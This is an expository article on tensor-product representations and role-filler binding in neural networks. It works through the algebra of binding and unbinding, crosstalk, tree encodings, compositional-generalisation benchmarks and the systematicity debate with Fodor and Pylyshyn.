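# Tensor-product representations and role-filler binding in neural networks

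## What is the binding problem?

A tensor-product representation encodes a structure, such as a sentence or a formula, as an array of numbers inside a neural network. Paul Smolensky devised it in the late 1980s to solve what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. A network that processes "cats chase dogs" has to hold the three words and the fact that the cats are doing the chasing. To do this, it must attach each word to its role in the sentence, in a form that the rest of the network can use. This is harder than holding the words alone.

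The name comes from neuroscience, where the problem includes how the brain joins a colour, a shape and a texture into one seen object. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example of a network with some units for colours and others for shapes. A red apple next to a green pear activates the units for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so does a green apple next to a red pear. The network detects every feature correctly but cannot tell the two scenes apart.

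Binding is still a problem for vision models. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), models that combine vision and language still do markedly worse than the brain when a scene is cluttered or its objects share features. But *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that large image models learn to group the parts of an object without any mechanism designed to do so. So people disagree about how much of the solution engineers have to build in.

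Smolensky presented the basic idea in 1987, while at the University of Colorado, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. ("Connectionist systems" is an older term for neural networks.) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) gave the full theory. Smolensky says the work on binding began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks cannot represent structured thought. He later worked at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research. Linguists know him better for optimality theory, a theory of grammar he developed with Alan Prince.

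Smolensky also expected other connectionists to object that a network with a good learning rule would find its own way to represent sentences, so theorists didn't need to work one out. He answered that the learning rules of the day were too weak, and that even if a network did learn to represent sentences, somebody would still have to explain how it did so. Learning methods have since become strong enough, but researchers are still trying to explain how the resulting networks represent sentences.

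### Local and distributed codes

A neural network consists of simple processing units, each of which holds a number called its activity. The activities of a group of units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector whose dimension is the number of units in the group. All of the network's representations at a given moment are vectors of this kind.

The simplest code gives each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Smolensky illustrates both with NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input, a window of seven letters, was represented locally, with a separate pool of units for each position and one unit per letter in each pool. Its output was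 distributed across units that stood for phonetic features, so the vowel in "we" was a pattern with 1 for "front" and "tensed", 0 for "back" and "nasal", and so on.

Distributed codes are attractive because they can give similar things similar vectors, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so these adjustments also make the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas were each represented by a single separate unit, the learning would not carry over unless the designer added an extra process to transfer it.

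### Why adding word vectors loses the sentence

An obvious way to represent a sentence as a vector is to add the vectors of its words entry by entry. If cats = (1, 3), chase = (0, 2) and dogs = (2, 1), then "cats chase dogs" is (3, 6). But "dogs chase cats" is also (3, 6), because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. With a thousand entries per word, the sum might reveal exactly which words are in the sentence, but it still wouldn't show who chases whom. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the same problem arises wherever structure matters. For instance, 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P".

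One solution is to give each pair of word and position its own vector, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. The two sentences then have different sums. But Smolensky lists three faults in the version of this scheme that assigns one unit to each pair. It needs as many units as there are words times positions, and most of them are inactive at any moment. It cannot represent a sentence longer than the designer planned for. And it does not give similar sentences similar vectors.

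With a separate code for each combination of word and position, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 20 positions requires a million codes. The lack of similarity between codes is arguably a worse problem, because nothing the network learns about cats as subjects applies to cats as objects. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, since a model would have to learn an independent vector for every combination.

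Hinton and colleagues had proposed a compromise, with one module of units for the agent of an action and another for the patient, the one acted upon. Any animal can appear in either module as a distributed pattern. The patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas resemble each other, but only when both animals are agents or both are patients. Smolensky called such codes semi-local. They spread each word over many units but tie its position to one fixed region of the network, so the limit on length remains and no two positions can have similar representations.

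### Fillers, roles and binding

Smolensky's remedy was to represent positions as patterns, as distributed codes already did with words. He describes a structure as a set of filler-role pairs. A filler is an element of the structure, such as a word, and its role is the position or relation it occupies. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the roles of subject, verb and object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers 3 and 7 have the roles of numerator and denominator. A filler can have several roles in the same structure, as "a" does in the string "aba", where it is both the first and the third letter.

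Each filler and each role has its own vector. Binding is the operation that combines a filler vector with a role vector so that the result records which filler has which role. The 50,000 words and 20 positions above then need 50,020 vectors and one rule for combining them. The rule works just as well for a pair that has never occurred before.

Adding each role vector to its filler does not record which filler has which role. If subject = (1, 2) and object = (2, −1), then "cats chase dogs", leaving the verb aside, becomes (1, 3) + (1, 2) + (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (6, 5). "Dogs chase cats" also gives (6, 5), because it adds the same four vectors. Smolensky's solution was to multiply each role vector with its filler instead. Greff and colleagues also survey other solutions, such as networks that keep a separate slot for each object and networks in which the units that describe one object fire in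 synchrony.

### Three operations on vectors

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For cats and dogs it is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. For vectors of a given length, a larger inner product means they point in more similar directions. The inner product of the two role vectors is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, which means they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

A set of vectors is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) are not independent, because the second is twice the first. The role vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are independent, but every other vector with two entries is a weighted sum of them. For example, (4, 3) is twice the first plus the second. A third independent role, for the verb, would therefore need a third dimension. Linear independence is a weaker condition than orthogonality, since (1,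 0) and (1, 1) are independent but not at right angles.

The outer product, or tensor product, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and keeps all the results in a table. For cats (down the side) and subject (along the top) it looks like this:

| × | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 6 |

Cats as object gives a different table, with rows (2, −1) and (6, −3), because every entry depends on both the word and the position. Adding the table for cats as subject to the one for dogs as object gives the rows (5, 0) and (5, 5), while adding the tables for dogs as subject and cats as object gives (4, 3) and (7, −1). The two sentences therefore have different sums. The sum of the tables for all the pairs in a structure is its tensor-product representation.

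### How a transformer moves information

Much of the later work on binding concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input, roughly one per word, and updates all of them at each layer. Attention carries information from one position to another. The network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it takes the inner product of that position's query with every key, divides by the square root of the keys' dimension d, and applies the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the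 rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. If the query at "chase" matches the key at "cats" far better than any other key, the result at "chase" is close to the value at "cats".

Each set of these matrices forms a head. The original model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, joined their outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix. A residual connection then adds the result to the vector already at that position. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the vector to 512 entries again. Another residual connection adds this result too. Because attention compares vectors without regard to their positions, Vaswani and colleagues add a positional encoding, which depends only on the position, to each word's vector at the start. This step also uses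 addition, but it keeps a separate vector for each word, so the input never becomes the single total that mixed up cats and dogs.

### New combinations of familiar parts

The main practical promise of binding is compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state that a fair test uses only parts and rules of combination that occurred in training, but in combinations that did not.

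The best-known test is SCAN, introduced by Lake and Baroni (2017) in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network translates commands into sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, along with "run twice", "walk opposite left" and many other commands with other verbs. The network is then tested on all the longer commands that contain "jump". The best of their recurrent networks, which process words one at a time, got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni instead held back a random fifth of all commands for testing, the best network scored 99.8%. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data improved accuracy on the rest gradually, to 38.3% with eight examples and 88.4% with 32, which suggests that the network had not grasped the rule for "twice".

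The COGS benchmark (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to real language. The task is to turn an English sentence into a logical formula that marks who did what to whom. In training, "hedgehog" occurs as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") but never as an object. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", which puts a familiar filler in a new role. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but 16 to 35% on the generalisation set. They did worst when a whole phrase appeared in a new role, as when "the cake on the plate" appeared only as an object in training and "the cake on the table" was a subject in the test.

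A poor score on COGS can come from narrow training data, although many people blamed the architecture for this one. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, such as ones with adjectives or relative clauses, and a transformer's accuracy on that same moved-phrase case rose from about 2% to above 90%. Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds left accuracy at 1.7%. A comparison of two architectures therefore means little unless both had the same training data.

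Tests also differ in how far they go beyond the training range. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), which introduced a large set of generated mathematics questions, separates interpolation tests, with new questions of the types used in training, from extrapolation tests, with questions harder than any in training. If a network is trained to add numbers below a thousand, a new sum in that range tests interpolation and a sum of six-digit numbers tests extrapolation. SCAN's random split tests interpolation. Its "jump" split tests commands that are just as short but contain combinations held out of training. A high interpolation score is therefore weak evidence of compositional generalisation.

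SCAN also has an extrapolation test, in which networks train on commands that require up to 22 actions and are tested on commands that require 24 to 48. Lake and Baroni's best result was 20.8%. Specialised methods have since achieved near-perfect scores on both SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that they rely either on extra training data or on drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. General-purpose models have made uneven progress. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two small open language models from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters. Both scored 81 to 84% on COGS, but neither exceeded 24% on SCAN's longer commands.

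## How does a tensor-product representation store a structure and recover its parts?

Anyone who sets up a tensor-product representation has to make three choices: how to split structures into roles and fillers, which vector stands for each filler, and which vector stands for each role. The rest is arithmetic. If a structure has the fillers f₁, f₂ and so on in the roles r₁, r₂ and so on, its representation is

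T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ

Each term fᵢrᵢᵀ is the outer product of a filler and its role, with the filler's entries down the side of the table and the role's along the top. The notation fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ means the same thing and is handier when a product has more than two factors.

Splitting an ordered structure into roles and fillers turns it into an unordered set of pairs. Smolensky writes the string "aba" as {a/r₁, b/r₂, a/r₃}, where a/r₁ means that "a" fills the first position. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, because each pair includes its own position. The pairs can therefore be combined by addition, even though adding bare word vectors loses their order.

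### A two-letter example

Take the string "ab", with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), r₁ = (1, 1) for the first position and r₂ = (0, 1) for the second. The outer product of a and r₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The outer product of b and r₂ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is

| T | | |
|---|---|---|
| | 1 | 1 |
| | 0 | 1 |

The string "ba" uses the same four vectors but pairs them differently. Its table has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the two strings have different representations.

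In a network, each entry of T is the activity of one binding unit. Each pair of a filler unit and a role unit has its own binding unit, so the number of binding units is the number of filler units times the number of role units. For a single binding, a binding unit's activity is the product of its filler unit's and role unit's activities, and each further binding adds its own product. For example, if a filler unit responds to vowels and a role unit responds to positions near the start of a word, their binding unit responds to vowels near the start of a word.

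The network can form bindings one after another while the binding units accumulate the results. If it has several copies of the filler and role units, it can also form several bindings at once. Smolensky points out that the number of bindings a network can form at once therefore doesn't depend on the number it can hold. He thinks human vision has the same property. People hold a whole scene in mind, but in about 50 milliseconds they can bind features to locations in only a small region of it. Codes that give each position its own units don't have this property.

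### Exact unbinding

Unbinding means multiplying T by a suitable vector u, that is, taking the inner product of u with each row of T. For a single binding frᵀ, the result is the filler f multiplied by the number r · u. For the whole sum it is

Tu = Σ fᵢ(rᵢ · u)

To recover the filler of role j, we need a vector uⱼ whose inner product with rⱼ is 1 and with every other role is 0. When we multiply T by uⱼ, every term except fⱼ vanishes, so Tuⱼ = fⱼ. Smolensky calls these unbinding vectors. In linear algebra, they are the dual vectors of the roles.

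The unbinding vectors uⱼ exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Subtracting from rⱼ its projection onto the space of all weighted sums of the other roles leaves a remainder, w, that is orthogonal to every other role. Because rⱼ is not a weighted sum of the other roles, w is not zero. The subtracted part is orthogonal to w, so rⱼ · w equals w · w. Dividing w by w · w therefore gives uⱼ, which has an inner product of 1 with rⱼ and 0 with every other role.

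In the example, the part of r₁ that lies along r₂ is (0, 1). Subtracting it from r₁ leaves w = (1, 0), whose inner product with itself is 1, so u₁ = (1, 0). The part of r₂ that lies along r₁ is (½, ½). Subtracting it from r₂ leaves w = (−½, ½), whose inner product with itself is ½, so u₂ = (−1, 1). Multiplying T by u₁ gives (1, 0), which is a, and multiplying it by u₂ gives (0, 1), which is b.

In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) describe a shortcut for when there are as many roles as dimensions. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, the rows of its inverse are the unbinding vectors. They assume orthogonal vectors of length 1 for convenience, but note that linear independence is enough.

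The proof holds for any fillers, so the vector u₁ recovers whatever is in the first position, even a filler that has never been there before. This is why people hope tensor products will help with compositional generalisation. The proof requires each role to have only one filler. If two fillers share a role, unbinding returns their sum.

The role vectors must be linearly independent. Suppose we add a third position with r₃ = (1, 2), which is r₁ + r₂. Any vector that has an inner product of 1 with r₁ and 0 with r₂ must have an inner product of 1 with r₃. An unbinding vector for r₁ would need that last product to be 0, so none exists. Some different structures also end up with the same table. For example, the letter "a" in the third position alone has the same table as "a" in both the first and second positions.

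Fillers and roles enter the product in the same way, so a filler can also be used to retrieve its role. Multiplying T by a from the left picks out its first row, (1, 1), which is r₁, the position of "a" in the string. For "aba", the result would be r₁ + r₃. Retrieving roles this way requires the fillers, rather than the roles, to be linearly independent.

### Crosstalk

Computing an unbinding vector requires knowledge of all the other roles. A simpler method is to multiply T by the role vector itself, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding. It gives the right filler, apart from a scale factor, if the roles are orthogonal. The roles in the example aren't, since r₁ · r₂ = 1, and each result contains some of the wrong letter:

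| Probe | Result | In terms of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (1, 0) | (1, 0) | a |
| u₂ = (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | b |
| r₁ = (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2a + b |
| r₂ = (0, 1) | (1, 1) | a + b |

This contamination is called crosstalk. When the probe is rᵢ, the wrong filler from role j has a weight of (rᵢ · rⱼ)/(rᵢ · rᵢ) relative to the correct filler. This weight is ½ for the first position and 1 for the second, because r₁ is longer than r₂ and so its filler contributes more to the sum. A later stage of the network that only has to pick the likeliest letter will get the first position right, but it can't identify the second because "a" and "b" have equal weight there.

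Orthogonal roles would prevent crosstalk, but they have a drawback of their own. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, gives the rule for how similar two bindings are:

(f₁ ⊗ r₁) · (f₂ ⊗ r₂) = (f₁ · f₂)(r₁ · r₂)

If two roles are orthogonal, the inner product of their bindings is zero even when the fillers are identical. "Cats" as subject and "cats" as object then have unrelated representations, the fault Smolensky found in codes with separate units for each position. If all the vectors have length 1 and the roles have an inner product of 0.5, the two bindings of "cats" also have an inner product of 0.5, so some of what the network learns about one will carry over to the other.

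Exact unbinding removes the crosstalk between overlapping roles, but it amplifies noise if the roles are too similar. For example, the roles (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are linearly independent, but the unbinding vector for the second is (0, 10), which multiplies any error in the second column of the table by ten.

### More roles than dimensions

Local and semi-local codes can only represent structures up to a fixed length. A tensor-product representation can use more role vectors than those vectors have dimensions, with some loss of accuracy. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. By his definition, every filler affects the representation however long the structure is, but beyond some length different structures can have the same representation.

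He worked out how fast accuracy falls as a string gets longer, with no limit on its length, when the role vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in N dimensions. With self-addressing unbinding, the average size of the crosstalk from one role to another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.008 for 10,000. The crosstalk is small because random directions in a large space are usually close to orthogonal. The sizes of the errors add up to the size of the correct filler once the string has about √(π(N − 1)/2) + 1 elements, which is 13 for 100 dimensions and 126 for 10,000.

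Smolensky notes that these figures are pessimistic because errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel. If their signs are random, n errors add up to only about √n times the size of one. The number of elements the network can hold then grows roughly in proportion to N instead of √N. Exact unbinding also does better than these figures suggest, since N random vectors in N dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. It fails only when the string has more than N elements.

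### Earlier codes as special cases

If every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the table for a binding also has a single 1. NETtalk used this local code for its input. In the semi-local code, only the role vectors have this form, so each column of T is a copy of one filler. For example, with r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), the string "ab" has a in the first column and b in the second.

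Smolensky went through the neural network models of the 1980s and found that nearly all of their codes for structures were special cases of the tensor-product representation. Some were tensor products with units missing. For instance, David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton's code for triples of letters keeps only the diagonal of a tensor product of three vectors.

Smolensky shows that networks with local, semi-local and fully distributed codes behave in essentially the same way if every unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units, because a linear transformation turns one code into another. But damage to a few units affects these networks differently depending on the code, and so do the usual learning rules. The equivalence also no longer holds when units respond nonlinearly, as they do in almost all modern networks.

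### Learning to unbind

The Hebb rule, one of the oldest learning rules, also produces T. It strengthens each connection by the product of the activities at its two ends. If connections run from role units to filler units, each presentation of a role with its filler adds frᵀ to the weight matrix, so the final matrix is T. Self-addressing unbinding is then the same as recall from an associative memory, and crosstalk is the usual interference between memories that aren't orthogonal.

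The Widrow-Hoff rule, or delta rule, instead adjusts the weights to correct errors. It applies the current weights M to a role r, compares the result with the correct filler f, and adds a small multiple of (f − Mr)rᵀ to M. If the roles are linearly independent, each role vector retrieves its own filler exactly after enough repetitions. For "ab", the weights converge to a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which maps r₁ to a and r₂ to b with no crosstalk.

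Smolensky considered using these error-correcting weights in place of T. But the rule requires repeated passes through the whole set of pairs, whereas a new binding can be added to T in a single step. The resulting representation is also much harder to write down and analyse.

He also showed how a network could use the same rule to find the unbinding vectors. The network has one output unit for each role and learns to activate only that unit when given the role's vector. After training, the weight matrix is the inverse of the matrix of role vectors, and its rows are the unbinding vectors. If the connections work in both directions, a role vector activates its unit, which then sends back the role's unbinding vector as a pattern of activity.

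When there are more roles than dimensions, no exact unbinding vectors exist. Smolensky defined the best set of role vectors for this case as the one that minimises the average squared error in the recovered fillers. A network can learn this set by sending activity around a loop and adjusting its weights according to how the activity changes from one pass to the next. In all these methods, the designer has to decide what the roles are.

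### Continuous and blended structures

A stretch of speech doesn't have a first, second and third element, but it can still have a tensor-product representation. The role becomes a point in time, t, and an integral replaces the sum:

T = ∫ f(t) r(t)ᵀ dt

Smolensky gives the example of a speech signal's energy in one frequency band. Five role units represent the time and four filler units represent the energy. Each value is represented by a bump of activity centred on the matching unit. The binding of energy level 2 to time 4 is a two-dimensional bump on a grid of 20 binding units. If the time is 4.2 instead, the bump shifts slightly along the time axis. Adding the bumps for all the times gives a blurred graph of energy against time.

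If the energy stays constant over an interval, that part of the integral reduces to a single binding, whose role vector is the integral of r(t) over that interval. The ordinary sum of bindings is therefore a special case of the integral. But a network with five role units can have at most five independent role vectors, so it can't recover the energy exactly at every instant.

A tensor-product representation stores a blend of fillers the same way it stores a single filler, because the outer product is linear in each of its factors. A sound that is 70% "a" and 30% "b" can have the filler vector 0.7a + 0.3b, and unbinding returns the same mixture. A conventional symbolic program would have to choose one letter or add a new symbol for the mixture.

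### Positional and contextual roles

A tensor-product representation can use any set of roles, but the choice affects what a network can easily learn. The examples so far use positional roles, such as "first" and "second". Smolensky also discusses contextual roles, which describe an element by its neighbours. With contextual roles, the string "aba" has three bindings: "a" between the start of the string and "b", "b" between two "a"s, and "a" between "b" and the end.

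Contextual roles suit rules that depend on neighbours. The regular English past tense depends on the verb's last sound, whatever its position, as in "weeded", "buzzed" and "bussed". David Rumelhart and James McClelland's model of the past tense therefore used contextual roles. These roles also help when one sum has to hold several structures. With positional roles, the sum for the pairs "ab" and "cd" is the same as the sum for "ad" and "cb". Contextual roles distinguish the two cases, because "a" has the role "has b as its right neighbour" in the first and "has d as its right neighbour" in the second.

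However, a list of contexts doesn't always determine the string. The strings "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of contextual bindings, since both contain an "a" at the start, an "a" at the end and an "a" between two others. Using more neighbours on each side restricts this problem to longer strings but doesn't remove it.

Which roles people use is an empirical question. Smolensky cites research on a patient with brain damage who, when spelling a list of words, sometimes inserted letters from earlier words. These letters tended to keep their position from the earlier word, measured from the right edge as well as the left. This suggests that people encode a letter's position relative to both ends of a word when they spell.

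A contextual role is a small structure, so it can also have a tensor-product representation. The vowel "i" in "weed" has the role "between w and d", and the tensor product of the vectors for "w" and "d" can represent this role. Binding the vowel to the role then gives w ⊗ i ⊗ d, a three-dimensional array of numbers instead of a two-dimensional table.

Tensor products can also represent statements of fact. Smolensky and colleagues represent the fact that an apple is with John at a certain time as the product of four vectors, which stand for the relation "is at", the apple, John and the time. The system stores all its facts about a story as a sum of such products. To find where the apple is at that time, the system takes the inner product of the sum with the vectors for "is at", the apple and the time, which leaves the vector for John. If John then drops the apple, the system adds the negative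 of the product for "the apple is with John", which cancels the fact carried forward from the previous moment.

### Trees

In a standard analysis, the sentence "cats chase dogs" consists of "cats" and the phrase "chase dogs", which has two parts of its own, so the sentence has a tree of the form [A [B C]]. In 1990, Smolensky gave every position in a tree its own role vector but left building those vectors from smaller ones to later work. Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky built them from two basic vectors, r₀ for a left branch and r₁ for a right branch, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*.

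The role of a deeper position is the product of the branches that lead to it, with the branch nearest the root written last. To reach B, one goes right and then left, so its role is r₀ ⊗ r₁. To reach C, one goes right twice. The tree is therefore

[A [B C]] = A ⊗ r₀ + B ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + C ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁

The last two terms have the factor r₁ in common, so this is the same as

A ⊗ r₀ + (B ⊗ r₀ + C ⊗ r₁) ⊗ r₁

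The expression in brackets is the representation that [B C] would have on its own. The phrase is thus a filler, bound to the right-branch role just as a single word would be. If C were itself a phrase, its representation would replace C in the formula.

A ⊗ r₀ is a two-dimensional table and B ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ is a three-dimensional block, so they can't be added entry by entry. Legendre and colleagues keep a separate group of units for each depth, and the "+" between terms of different depths means placing them side by side. With three units per filler and two per role, depth d takes 3 × 2ᵈ units, so a network that covers depths zero through four needs 93 in total.

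Miyata, Smolensky and Legendre (1993), in *Distributed Representation and Parallel Processing of Recursive Structures*, use the same units for every depth by filling the unused places with a third vector, v, so that all the products have the same number of factors. In a network that goes down to depth two, A ⊗ r₀ becomes A ⊗ v ⊗ r₀, and all three terms then have the same shape. Trees up to the chosen depth can still be recovered exactly if r₀, r₁ and v are linearly independent.

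### Working on a whole tree at once

To extract the right-hand branch of a tree, one takes the inner product of the last factor of each term with the unbinding vector u₁. For [A [B C]], this gives

A(r₀ · u₁) + (B ⊗ r₀ + C ⊗ r₁)(r₁ · u₁) = B ⊗ r₀ + C ⊗ r₁

because r₀ · u₁ = 0 and r₁ · u₁ = 1. Using u₀ instead gives A. To join two trees p and q into a new one, one computes p ⊗ r₀ + q ⊗ r₁. These are the operations that the programming language Lisp calls car, cdr and cons, and complex programs for handling trees can be built out of them.

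All three operations are linear, so applying one to a weighted sum of representations gives the same weighted sum of the results. A linear operation on a vector is multiplication by a matrix, which is what a layer of connection weights does. A layer can therefore extract or join whole phrases in one step, however many words they contain, as long as the tree is no deeper than the network can hold.

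Several operations in a row also take only one step, because the product of several matrices is another matrix. Legendre and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that turns sentences into logical formulas of the form verb(agent, patient). In a passive sentence such as "All connectionists are feared by Minsky", the patient comes first and the agent comes last. Starting from the root of the sentence's tree, the patient is reached by going left once, the verb by going right, left, then right, and the agent by going right three times. A Lisp program would extract these parts one by one and then join them in the new order. The network does all of this at once with a single layer of weights, computed in advance by multiplying and adding the matrices for the individual operations. The agent and patient can be phrases of any shape, up to a total depth of four.

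The network's designers calculated these weights instead of training the network to learn them, so the demonstration shows that a network can rearrange whole phrases in parallel, but not that training would lead it to do so. The network also needed a separate, nonlinear circuit to choose between active and passive sentences. This circuit checked for an auxiliary verb, such as "are", at the position where a passive sentence has one, and switched on the weights for that type of sentence.

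Smolensky later proved, more generally, that a single matrix can compute any function that combines the basic tree operations with the replacement of one symbol by another. For trees of unlimited depth this matrix is infinite, but it consists of one finite block repeated endlessly, so a finite set of numbers determines what the function does at every depth.

Linguists have applied the method to more realistic grammars. In *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars*, beim Graben and Gerth (2018) treat a formal version of Noam Chomsky's minimalist program, in which one operation merges two trees and another moves a phrase to a higher position. They prove that both operations are piecewise linear on tensor-product representations, meaning that each is linear within a class of trees but needs different matrices for different classes, just as active and passive sentences did. Their worked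 example derives "Douglas loved deadlines" in eight merges and moves.

A single linear layer can't learn every task on structures, however. Smolensky gives the example of four strings, "ax", "bx", "ay" and "by". The representations of "ax" and "by" add up to the same table as those of "bx" and "ay", because both sums contain the same four bindings. A linear layer's outputs for the two pairs must therefore also have equal sums, so its outputs for three of the strings determine its output for the fourth.

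This helps when meanings combine regularly. A layer that has learned the right outputs for "cold tea", "hot tea" and "cold soup" will produce the regular output for "hot soup" without being trained on it. But if it has learned "cold tea", "hot tea" and "cold dog", its output for "hot dog" must represent a warm animal instead of the food. Smolensky expected networks to need additional units between input and output to handle such exceptions by responding to particular combinations of bindings.

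## Does it answer the argument that neural networks cannot represent structured thought?

An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this observation to build the argument against neural networks that Smolensky set out to answer. They call the property systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. By contrast, someone who memorises a phrase book can learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

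Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They would bet that the same is true of most animals. For example, an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, defends a similar claim about honeybees, partly on the evidence that they can take shortcuts they have never flown before.

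Systematicity concerns which thoughts a mind can have. Its nearest counterpart in a trained network is compositional generalisation, which SCAN and COGS measure.

### The argument step by step

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and this is a psychological law rather than a coincidence.
2. A theory of the mind's basic design has to explain why this law holds. It isn't enough for the theory to allow minds that obey it.
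3. The law makes sense if the mental representations of the two thoughts share the same parts, and if mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged.
4. A network without such parts and processes leaves the law unexplained.
5. A network with such parts and processes implements a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.
6. Neural networks therefore either fail to explain thought or explain only how the brain runs a symbol system.

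Fodor and Pylyshyn call a theory classical if it has both structured representations and processes that respond to their structure. In one of their examples, whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on a classical machine's tape, the machine writes "P". The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a physical part, so a single rule covers it and every other conjunction, however complex its parts.

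In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The node has no parts corresponding to those of its label, and the network would run the same way with different labels. It could have a connection from "A and B" to "A" but lack one from "A and B and C" to "A". Fodor and Pylyshyn joke that a network could just as well draw such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

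Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading each node over many units doesn't help, because a pattern across a hundred units can be as indivisible in meaning as a single unit. They also reject features such as "John as agent" and "the girl as patient", because "John as agent" has no more in common with "John as patient" than with any other feature. Smolensky himself makes a similar complaint about codes with a separate unit for each pair of filler and role. A designer could add a node for "the girl loves John" to every network that has one for "John loves the girl", but Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know what mechanism makes this happen in nature.

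### Smolensky's reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that nobody had a serious proposal for giving networks constituents, meaning parts that have meanings of their own. The tensor-product representation is such a proposal. Leaving the verb aside, it represents the two thoughts as

John ⊗ subject + girl ⊗ object

girl ⊗ subject + John ⊗ object

Both sums use the same four vectors and operations, so a network that can bind either filler to either role can represent both thoughts. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) adds that connectionists had tried many times to represent structure, starting as early as 1981, so Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that the approach excluded it.

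Tensor-product representations answer the charge that networks have no constituents, but critics can reply that such a network merely implements a symbol system. Smolensky wanted to avoid mere implementation. He expected a network that only implemented symbolic AI to run faster and tolerate hardware faults better, but to be just as brittle. He also thought that connectionists who ignored symbols would never get beyond simple tasks.

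There are three main positions on how symbols relate to networks. Eliminativism is the view that networks make symbols unnecessary, so a finished theory of the mind won't mention them. (Fodor and Pylyshyn use the word for a different view, that psychology can do without mental representations of any kind, and note that connectionists reject it.) Implementationalism is the view that the mind is a symbol system and that networks describe the machinery it runs on. Limitivism, Smolensky's position, is the view that networks approach symbol systems only in a limit. On this view, symbolic rules are a useful approximation, as Newton's laws are for large, slow objects, while the exact laws concern units and connections.

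Crosstalk illustrates limitivism. The crosstalk between random role vectors shrinks as the vectors gain dimensions, so a very large network behaves almost as if it held a list of separate letters. A small network makes errors that one can explain from the vectors but not from the list.

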